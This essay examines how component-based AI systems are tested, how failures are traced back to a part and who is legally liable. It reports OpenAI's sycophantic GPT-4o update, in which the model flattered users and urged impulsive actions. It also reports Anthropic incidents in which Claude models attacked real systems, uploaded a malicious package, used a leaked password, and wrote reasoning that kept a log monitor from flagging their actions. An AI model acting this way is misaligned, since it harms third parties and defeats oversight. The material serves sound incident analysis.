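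Emmerson and colleagues' own index gives letter grades to 18 models and to the companies behind them. It draws on 19 public benchmarks covering four kinds of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A model's grade can change even when its behaviour does not. Scoring each test item by the model's worst response instead of its average lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Users can also choose how much a model's general ability counts against it:

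score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when *w* is zero and 57 when *w* is 0.5.

In a survey of 21 people who tried the index, 20 said they understood what the scores represent, but only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent. Readers of a certificate could easily have the same gap in understanding, so the certificate should state its limits next to the grade.

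### Effects that pass along a supply chain

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that most audits test either a model alone or a finished application from outside. Testing the model alone misses how later components affect its behaviour. Testing the application from outside shows the outcome, but not how it arose or who should fix it. Neumann and Singh call the accumulated effects of components on one another the *cascade*.

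Their example is a hypothetical mental-health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server then passes an intervention plan to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's moment of stress ends up as a formal report.

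Each part may have worked as intended. The database found relevant messages and the model followed the plan, so testing either alone might reveal no fault. An outside test could detect the excessive response without showing that the added messages had changed the classification. Different companies may run these parts, and each usually sees only its own. Using an open-weight model would not solve this, because the services around it can still be closed.

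Neumann and Singh illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) provides more concrete evidence, with 18 cases from 11 groups of software frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build harnesses. It examines whether, after a framework changes, a safety monitor's evidence still reaches the code that enforces a policy. A detector may recognise a problem, but the framework can drop its finding. Testing the detector and the enforcing code separately would not catch this. The researchers found such failures by planting a known payload and checking whether the monitor received it and, in some cases, whether the system's decision changed.

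Averages can hide a similar problem. *RADE* (2026) gives the example of a router, which decides whether a request goes to a cheap or an expensive model. The router may predict the better choice accurately on average and still send the most dangerous requests to the cheap model.

### Why certifiers still need component tests

Testing components separately takes much less work than testing every complete system. Five models, four retrievers and six classifiers require 15 component tests, whereas testing every combination of them would require 120. A classifier's supplier can also give the same test results to every customer.

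Sometimes the component is the only thing available to test. The publisher of an open-weight model has no finished product to attack, and a supplier of guard classifiers may not know which models its customers will use. Component tests also make comparisons fairer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) plugs each guardrail into the same agent and measures how often it lets unsafe instructions through, how many safe instructions it blocks and how much it slows the agent. If each supplier used a different agent, a buyer could not tell whether a better score came from a better guardrail or an easier test. The ranking may still change on the buyer's own agent.

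A bad component test result is more conclusive than a good one. If a classifier misses most disclosures in Polish when the shop tests it alone, it will miss the same replies in the product, and the shop can reject it without further testing. A classifier that does well still has to pass the product test. Component tests are therefore useful for choosing parts and locating faults, but a certifier should decide whether to approve a product by testing the configuration wherever possible.

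### A safety case for the shop's assistant

A *safety case* is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim about a system in a stated use. The AI Security Institute, which has worked on such cases for safeguards against misuse, says the first two decisions are what to measure and what result is good enough for a given level of risk. The shop made both decisions in its specification.

Suppose the shop has closed the gaps between the contracts for its retriever, model and output classifier, and has run the tests. Attackers obtained another customer's data in 16 of 800 conversations with the classifier off and 2 of 800 with it on. The safety case could look like this:

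| Part of the argument | Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole product | Fewer than 1% of attack conversations disclose another customer's data. | 2 disclosures in 800, so a rate below 0.8% at 95% confidence | Real attackers are more skilled than the testers. |
| Retriever | Its documents rarely contain another customer's details. | Code that matches account numbers, and failures in 0.5% of attack conversations | Staff add notes that bypass the removal of other people's details. |
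| Model | It rarely adds personal data from anywhere except the documents and the customer's own messages. | Failures in 2% of attack conversations | The provider changes the model. |
| Output classifier | It stops disclosures that the other parts let through. | 16 disclosures with it off and 2 with it on | Replies are in a language the shop did not test. |
| Identity | Customers use the product that the shop tested. | Version records and the provider's written confirmation | The provider does not report a change. |
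| Usefulness | The assistant turns away fewer than 2% of ordinary requests. | 15 false refusals in 1,500 requests, so a rate below 1.6% at 95% confidence | Customers start asking different questions. |

The claim about the whole product depends on the product test and the identity claim, not on the results for the three parts. Adding the retriever's and model's failure rates supports only a failure rate of at most 2.5%, which does not meet the target. The component evidence helps explain the result and shows which claims a later change would affect.

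The classifier seems to stop 14 of every 16 disclosures, or 88%, but this estimate is also imprecise. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 99%. An assessor should accept that the classifier helps, but not that it stops 88% of disclosures.

The claim about the account-number check also needs careful wording. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which studies agents that must supply evidence for each action, separates failure rates that are zero by design from risks that have to be measured. Its gate always rejects actions without accepted evidence, but the checkers that accept evidence can make mistakes, so the researchers measured those mistakes separately. Similarly, even if the shop's code never fetches another customer's file, an employee can still write a neighbour's address in the correct customer's file.

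The shop's attack tests are controlled experiments. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends combining different kinds of evidence, because a large controlled test can be more precise but a small live deployment is more realistic. The shop could add incident records from its first months of operation, although few reported incidents might only mean that customers did not notice the disclosures.

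### What to retest after a change

A claim about a component can become invalid even if the component has not changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that developers leave unchanged when they update the underlying model. In nine test conditions involving an attack, detection of the targeted category of harm fell by at least ten percentage points at the old threshold. A shift in the system's inputs can also invalidate a claim, and *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies systems that answer only when they are reliable enough, warns that a certificate can still appear valid after such a shift.

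The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count. A voluntary certificate could use the same idea and list in advance which changes need which tests. For the shop, the list might be:

| Change | Claims that lapse | Minimum retest |
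|---|---|---|
| New model version or further fine-tuning | Model, classifier, whole product, usefulness and any claim about a probe | Full product test with the classifier on and off; new thresholds for probes |
| Unannounced change by the provider | Identity, and every claim that depends on the provider's model or filters | A fixed set of requests at regular intervals, then the full test if the results move |
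| New system prompt | Model, classifier, whole product, usefulness | Full product test with the classifier on and off |
| New classifier version or threshold | Classifier, whole product, usefulness | Saved replies as a first check, then the product test with fresh attacks |
| New kinds of document or a new search engine | Retriever, model, classifier, whole product, usefulness | Searches for planted records, then the full product test |
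| Harness update | Whole product, usefulness, and any component claim whose inputs or verdicts pass through the changed code | A planted payload at every handover, then the product test |
| New tool or permission | Whole product, usefulness and possibly the definition of harm | A revised claim, then tests of actions as well as text |
| New language | Every claim, for conversations in that language | Component and product tests in that language |
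| New attack method, with no change to the product | Retriever, model, classifier and whole product, against that attack | The new attack on the whole product with the classifier on and off |

Every row of the table affects the claim about the whole product, so the shop must still test the whole product even when it has component evidence. That evidence can provide a temporary limit on the disclosure rate while the shop prepares the test. If only the output classifier changes, and it can only block replies, the results for the retriever and model still support a disclosure rate of at most 2.5% against the attacks in the original tests. The shop could then decide whether to accept 2.5% for a week or keep the old classifier until the new test is complete. After a model update, the shop has no such limit, because the model's 2% result no longer applies either.

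## Tracing a harmful outcome back to a component

In an earlier example, an employee wrote a neighbour's address in the customer's file, and the shop's assistant revealed it in a reply in Polish. The output classifier let the reply through because it worked only in English. Average results cannot explain this disclosure. The classifier could not have stopped it, even if it stops 88% of disclosures in tests. A component that makes almost no difference on average can also determine the outcome of a single case.

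Counting the causes of many failures can also mislead, because the count depends on which cases someone collected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked at 9,199 successful attacks from a public test of AI agents. In 84.9% of them, the attacker's text reached the agent in a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are the main weakness. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between outside services and local files.

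### The but-for test and sufficient sets

To explain a single failure, investigators usually ask whether the harm would have occurred without a particular fault. If not, that fault is a but-for cause. Without the employee's note, the assistant would have had no address to reveal, and a classifier that worked in Polish would probably have blocked the reply, so both faults are but-for causes. A failure that gets past several safeguards normally has several such causes, since any one of the safeguards could have prevented it.

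The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose that a bug had also made the retriever fetch the neighbour's file, so that the model read the address both there and in the note. If only one of these faults had occurred, the model would still have taken the address from the remaining document. Neither fault therefore passes the test, even though the address must have come from one of the two documents.

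Under a better test, a fault is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". One such set consists of the note, a model that repeats what it reads and a classifier that cannot handle Polish. Without the note, the other two conditions would not be sufficient. The bug is likewise necessary to a second set, so the note and the bug are both causes. A spelling mistake in the system prompt is not a cause, because both sets are sufficient without it.

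The conditions must have actually held. If the harness had cut the neighbour's file from the input to save space, the bug would still be a fault, but it would not have caused this disclosure. The investigator can find out whether the file was in the input only if the harness saved the model's full input.

Random outputs complicate both tests, because the same conditions may lead to a disclosure in nine conversations but not in the tenth. A set then counts as "sufficient" if it makes the harm very likely, and measuring that likelihood takes repeated runs.

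### Replaying a failure

An investigator can apply these tests by running the failed case again:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the full input to every model call, every tool result and classifier verdict, and the exact versions and settings. A provider may soon retire the version involved.
2. **Replay the case unchanged.** Do this many times to learn how often the harm recurs.
3. **Replace one suspect at a time.** Put in a working version, leave everything before that point as it was, and let the system continue.
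4. **Replace suspects together.** Two faults that would each have been enough show up only this way.
5. **Report probabilities.** Give the rate of harm with and without each fault, along with the margin of error.

For the case with both the note and the bug, the shop's results might look like this:

| What the shop changes | Disclosures in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Removes the employee's note | 88 |
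| Removes the neighbour's file | 89 |
| Removes both documents | 0 |
| Adds a classifier that works in Polish | 4 |
| Restores the previous system prompt | 91 |

Removing one document at a time would have cleared both. If a repair never causes a disclosure that would not otherwise have happened, the probability that it would have prevented this one is

(rate without the repair − rate with it) / rate without the repair.

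The probability is (90 − 4) / 90, or about 96%, for the classifier and close to 100% for the two documents together. These add up to more than 100% because the disclosure required both an address to reveal and a classifier that missed it.

Repetition also guards against mistaking a chance success for a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing failures in AI agents, tries several corrections to each step and attributes the failure to that step if any of them leads to success. Suppose later steps vary at random and an irrelevant correction has a 10% chance of coinciding with success. At least one of ten such corrections would then coincide with success 65% of the time, and the method would wrongly attribute the failure to that step.

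The order of the steps can distort the results too. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that reruns an agent from a chosen step. In one artificial test, harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong, and the published figures imply that each went wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Rerunning the first step also reruns the second, so the chance of harm falls from 100% to 9%, while rerunning only the second lowers it to 30%. The first step appears to matter more only because it comes earlier. Shapley values corrected this, giving the steps almost equal shares (0.44 and 0.45).

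Shah's tool can also look for the last step where a new attempt would still have changed the outcome. If a support agent obeys a malicious message and issues a refund, this rule should identify the decision to issue the refund, not the command that carried it out. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes, and it does not cover real tools with side effects.

A replay is good evidence only if it reproduces the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state with the same random seed always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it made every replay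 match the original. Investigators should compare an unedited replay with the original log, because replays can agree with one another without matching it. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. With a hosted model, exact replay may be impossible, in which case investigators can only compare how often outcomes occur.

Editing an agent's history does not undo its actions. If an agent sends a wrong refund and the investigator later deletes that step from its history, the money is still missing. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to either restart the run from a point before the refund or restore the money as well.

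Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, used replay to find which user messages had led a model to give an unsafe answer. They replaced messages with neutral text, regenerated the conversation and measured how much safer it became. They discarded any trial whose unedited replay did not match the original exactly. They then asked the model that had given the unsafe answer to identify the responsible messages. It scored 36 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen messages, compared with 64 for a model trained on the replay results. The low score is a reason to distrust a model's explanation of its own failure, although the comparison probably favoured the trained model because replays also supplied many of the test's correct answers.

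### How well automated attribution works

Replays take a lot of compute, so researchers have tried asking language models to read the log of a failed run and name the step responsible. The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests this on 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Shah puts the best early accuracy at about 14%.

Current models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the right step in 43–52% of short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25–39% of long runs, which average 29. They named the right agent more often, in 57–82% of long runs. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 28 long runs, so small differences between models mean little.

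*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to find the responsible step from a language model's internal activations. The table compares the system with random guessing and GPT-5.6 Luna, which read each log one step at a time.

| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, long runs | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% |
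| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The 91% would be good enough for many investigations, but we can probably infer little from it about natural failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each created by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The correct answer is therefore certain, but inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on other failures from the same benchmark, so it could learn what inserted errors look like. For the first four rows, they trained it on a separate collection.

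Access to the full record makes it considerably easier to find the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that includes everything each component read and wrote. One method found the right step 30% of the time with the full record and 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised the average from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, because it records only outputs.

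Benchmarks differ on which step is responsible for a failure. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, Who&When attributes the failure to the invention, because that is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. TraceElephant attributes it to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. A replay can show that correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but choosing between them is a judgement about responsibility.

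Experts also find it hard to agree on the exact step. On TraceElephant, experts working separately had an agreement score of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a score of 0.93 for the simpler question of whether the agent failed or the task itself was defective. The two sources use different data and possibly different formulas, but their scores suggest that investigators should answer the simpler question first. All of these benchmarks mainly concern agents that fail at ordinary tasks, so the accuracy measured on them may not carry over to safety failures.

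### Assigning contributions from one recording

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to divide credit among agents without rerunning any part of the system. A language model traces each part of the final answer back through the log to the text it came from. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose work was sufficient for that part. This step closely resembles the sufficient-set test.

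In one example, agent B finds a piece of evidence and agent C rewrites it, but agent E writes the answer from B's original text. B and E can produce the answer without C, so C gets no credit and B and E get half each. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents, and its rankings largely agreed with the results of those tests (correlation 0.81).

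The method depends on the language model's reading of the log, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is only one correct reading. It also seems poorly suited to identifying failed safeguards. The classifier that failed to block the neighbour's address added no text to the reply, so tracing the text back would lead to the employee's note, not to the classifier. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but did a lot of damage when they failed.

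### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

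OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published days later, gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

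Whether each change was a but-for cause depends on how much each one added to sycophancy, which OpenAI did not publish. Suppose three changes add to sycophancy separately, and the problem becomes serious at 10 points on some scale. If each change adds 4 points, the total is 12, and leaving out any one lowers it to 8, so each is a but-for cause even though none would have caused a serious problem alone. If each adds 6 points, the total is 18, and leaving out any one still leaves 12, so none is a but-for cause, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

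Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, so it could not separate their effects. That would take a full factorial test, which OpenAI did not report. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI had also reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, which it does not list among the causes, so a successful repair to one component does not show that the fault began there.

The release process also contributed. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts. The training changes and the decision to launch were both but-for causes of the harm to users, so naming only one would be accurate but incomplete.

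### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up the task, but a second configuration error prevented it, and the model went on to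 attack a third party.

The open connection was a but-for cause of every incident, because an isolated model could not have reached the victims. To find out what else mattered, Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with small changes:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as it did without them. |
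| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems it could touch | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last and 40% if it came three turns earlier. |
| Research model | Added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% without the statement. |
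| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, and the model mostly just read pages. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | The rate fell to zero. |

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated, but it seems to have discounted evidence that it was real. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet. A mistaken belief cannot fully explain its behaviour. In replays of the point where it committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the environment was real made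 the model acknowledge more often that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it was no less likely to continue.

The same explanation does not fit Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Its behaviour changed when Anthropic corrected that assumption. None of the original instructions stated which systems were off limits, which was probably also a cause.

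One run is not enough to judge how a component behaves. In the original incident, the research model stopped once it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, although each replay lasted at most ten actions.

Anthropic's replays do not isolate the effect of the false statement about internet access, because they start after the model had read it. Starting again with accurate instructions could harm more people if the replay used the real internet, and in a simulation the model would be right to think that nothing was real. Anthropic built simulations of similar tasks, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Replacing it with the newer Mythos 5.1 lowered the rate to 33%. However, both models took such actions only when they considered at least part of the situation fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results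 to real systems.

Anthropic had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. It found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it replayed. A separate monitor, which reviews logs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from it, so the same false claims about a simulation that accompanied the attack also kept the monitor from flagging many of the actions.

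Anthropic also looked for a cause in training and found no single one. However, it concluded that leaving out some training tasks that teach models to respect limits was a mistake. It had left them out partly because it feared they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these tasks showed less biased reasoning in simulations.

### When a company investigates itself

Only the companies had the records and model versions needed for these investigations, but they also had an interest in the answers. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. This diagnosis placed most of the fault in test environments that an outside partner had built. In September, Anthropic withdrew it and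 admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The later account deserves more trust, partly because it rests on replays and partly because it shifts blame towards Anthropic's own model and training. OpenAI was also more critical of itself in its second account, disclosing that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. But OpenAI published no measurements for checking its explanation.

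A company's claims in its own favour need closer checking. Anthropic's assessment also states that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and the safeguards in its products would add protection. Even an honest company can miss a cause if the fault is in a component it chose not to vary in its tests.

Outside scrutiny helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, then found it while preparing material for METR, the independent evaluator. Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

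To check a company's attribution, an outsider would need:

- the complete inputs, outputs and tool results, including those of safeguards that did nothing;
- the exact versions of the model and other components, in a form that still runs;
- the results of unchanged replays, and of every changed replay, including those that made no difference;
- the method the company used to search for similar incidents;
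- permission to question staff and to run new replays.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of events, but replaying the transcript requires the model. Under an agreement with Anthropic, METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This access lasts for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic describes it as wide-ranging but does not mention whether METR can run its own replays. If METR cannot, it can check the explanations Anthropic tested but cannot directly test one that Anthropic overlooked.

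## Liability for a component of an AI system

Once investigators know which faults led to a harm, a court still has to decide which companies must pay for it. One company may have supplied the model and another the guard classifier, while a third, the *integrator*, wrote the harness and sold the finished product. Such claims often rely on *product liability*, the law on harm from defective products. It usually imposes *strict liability*, meaning a company must pay even if it took reasonable care.

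### The EU directive

The European Union's main product liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An assistant already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially changes its risks, such as a new model, could bring it under the new one.

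Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, so the outcome of early cases may depend on which country's law applies.

The directive counts software as a product, even when it runs as an online service, so a hosted model or classifier can be a component of someone else's product. The directive does not count information as a product, so a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might argue that the advice was only information. That argument is much weaker if the system itself did something dangerous.

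Only some kinds of harm qualify: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Property and data that people use for work are partly or wholly excluded. A breach of privacy alone does not qualify, so the neighbour whose address the online shop's assistant disclosed would have to rely on data protection law, unless the disclosure led to something like an injury.

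A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The integrator is liable for a defect in its product even if the defect comes from a component it bought. The component's manufacturer is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective, unless the manufacturer proves that the product's defect is due to the integrator's design or instructions.

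An integrator also remains responsible for software that changes after the sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if it came from software within their control. This includes updates that they have agreed to let another company supply. An integrator that accepts automatic updates from its model supplier is therefore liable for defects those updates introduce.

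Noncommercial open-source software is exempt. If an integrator builds a volunteer's free classifier into a commercial product, the integrator, not the volunteer, is liable for the classifier's defects.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, their liability is *joint and several*, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the companies owe.

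### Evidence and presumptions

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but rarely has the logs. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, this includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. Running a new ablation would produce new evidence, so a claimant probably could not use this rule to demand one.

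The recitals also leave disclosure by third parties to national law. Someone who sues only the integrator may therefore struggle to get the model supplier's records, which is a practical reason to sue both.

A court must presume that a product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This could include some of the AI Act's rules, and it covers products that lack logging required by law.
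- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the product is complex and proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works internally. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

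These rules help an injured person more against the integrator than against its suppliers, because a presumption that the finished product is defective does not establish which component caused the defect.

### Garcia and the component-parts doctrine

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Under the *component-parts doctrine*, a company that sells a sound component is generally not liable merely because another company built a dangerous product with it. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) describes two situations in which the supplier is liable:

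- **Defective component.** The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
- **Substantial participation.** The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The case concerned Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. She sued the app's maker, its founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier model called LaMDA.

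Google asked the court to dismiss the claims. In deciding such a request, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they could support a claim. In May 2025 the court allowed the component claim to continue. Garcia had alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed technology to it, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services.

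The court limited this theory by saying that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. It also contrasted the case with one in which a car-seat supplier had designed its seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, and the court did not have to decide which components produced it. Some features Garcia listed, such as characters that stutter, may have come from the model, its later training or its prompts. Others, such as dots that made a character appear to be typing, were part of the app's interface. Testing the same model with a plain interface and neutral prompts would have helped separate Google's alleged contribution from Character.AI's.

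No court weighed that evidence. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The agreement included Google and the founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

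People disagree about how important the 2025 ruling is. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer called it historic, while Google denied having made the app or any component of it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* argues that courts could now draw in the entire AI supply chain. That is possible, but the ruling is a weak precedent for it because Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. Google had licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired its founders. A company that sells the same API to everyone is far less involved in designing its customers' products, though it could still be liable if the model itself were defective.

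The settlement also left open whether a chatbot's output can support a product liability claim. In another suicide case, Google argued that it cannot, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

### One fire under both sets of rules

Suppose an integrator sells an assistant that controls devices in the home. The assistant uses one company's model and another company's classifier, which checks each command before it runs. The classifier's specification requires a description of the device. The harness gives the full description to the model but sends the classifier only the device's nickname, "Spare room 2".

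A user asks the assistant to keep the spare room warm all night. The model switches on an old portable heater, which sets fire to the curtains. The user suffers burns and the house is damaged, for a total loss of €200,000. Investigators replay the request in a simulated house:

| What they change | Heater left on all night, in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Classifier off | 81 |
| Classifier receives the device's description | 4 |
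| Another company's model | 20 |
| Description and other model together | 1 |

By the same formula as in the shop's replays, there is a (80 − 4) / 80, or 95%, probability that sending the description would have prevented this fire. There is a 75% probability that using the other model would have prevented it. Both the harness and the model therefore contributed to the fire.

**Under the EU directive**, the user would probably win against the integrator without any of these figures. People can expect a home assistant not to leave a portable heater running unattended all night, and a fire is a typical result of doing so. The integrator would then owe the full €200,000.

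The replays matter more to the two suppliers. The third row is strong evidence for the classifier's supplier, because the classifier worked once it received the input its specification required. The second row shows only that the classifier did nothing in this configuration, not that it was defective.

The replays also cannot establish that the classifier was sound, because that depends on what people are entitled to expect of it. A court might decide, for example, that a safety classifier should block any command for a device it cannot identify.

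The fourth row is worrying for the model's supplier, but it does not settle whether the model is defective. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The other model might also refuse many harmless requests, which this test did not measure.

**In Florida**, the user would have to prove each required fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The 95% and 75% figures would both meet that standard for causation. They would not prove a defect, but the user could cite the other model as evidence that a safer design was available. Courts in many US states give such evidence considerable weight if the alternative was practical.

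The classifier's supplier would probably not be liable if it had only sold the classifier. If its engineers had helped write the code that sent the nickname, the user could allege substantial participation, even though the classifier worked as specified. The user would need emails and design records to show who wrote or approved the code, because replays cannot show this.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of the fault, so a jury may need to divide the loss. The probabilities of 95% and 75% cannot serve as shares because they total 170%. A Shapley calculation gives one possible division. Repairing the harness prevents 76 of the 80 bad outcomes if done first and 19 if done after changing the model, an average of 47.5. Changing the model prevents 60 if done first and 3 if done after repairing the harness, an average of 31.5. These averages give the harness a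 share of about 60% and the model about 40%.

A jury could reasonably reject that split. Shapley values measure how much each repair would have helped, whereas a jury dividing fault also considers how careless each company was. The integrator ignored a written requirement, and the model's supplier may have had no warning that anyone would connect a heater.

### Why a sound component can leave a defective product

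A specification records what a supplier promised under stated conditions, but the legal standard is the safety people can expect from the product in foreseeable use. In the example, the classifier met its specification, but the assistant was still unsafe because the harness did not meet the conditions in that specification. The systems in the earlier examples with retrieval and staff notes failed in the same way.

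A component can also meet its specification and still be defective if the specification is too weak. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A guard classifier is plausibly in the same category. A supplier's own figures might not protect it, because a guard can catch nearly all bluntly worded requests, as Llama Guard 3 did in Karne's test, and still miss nearly all the indirect ones that the model would answer. A supplier that advertised only the first result could meet its specification and still fall short of the safety a court considers reasonable.

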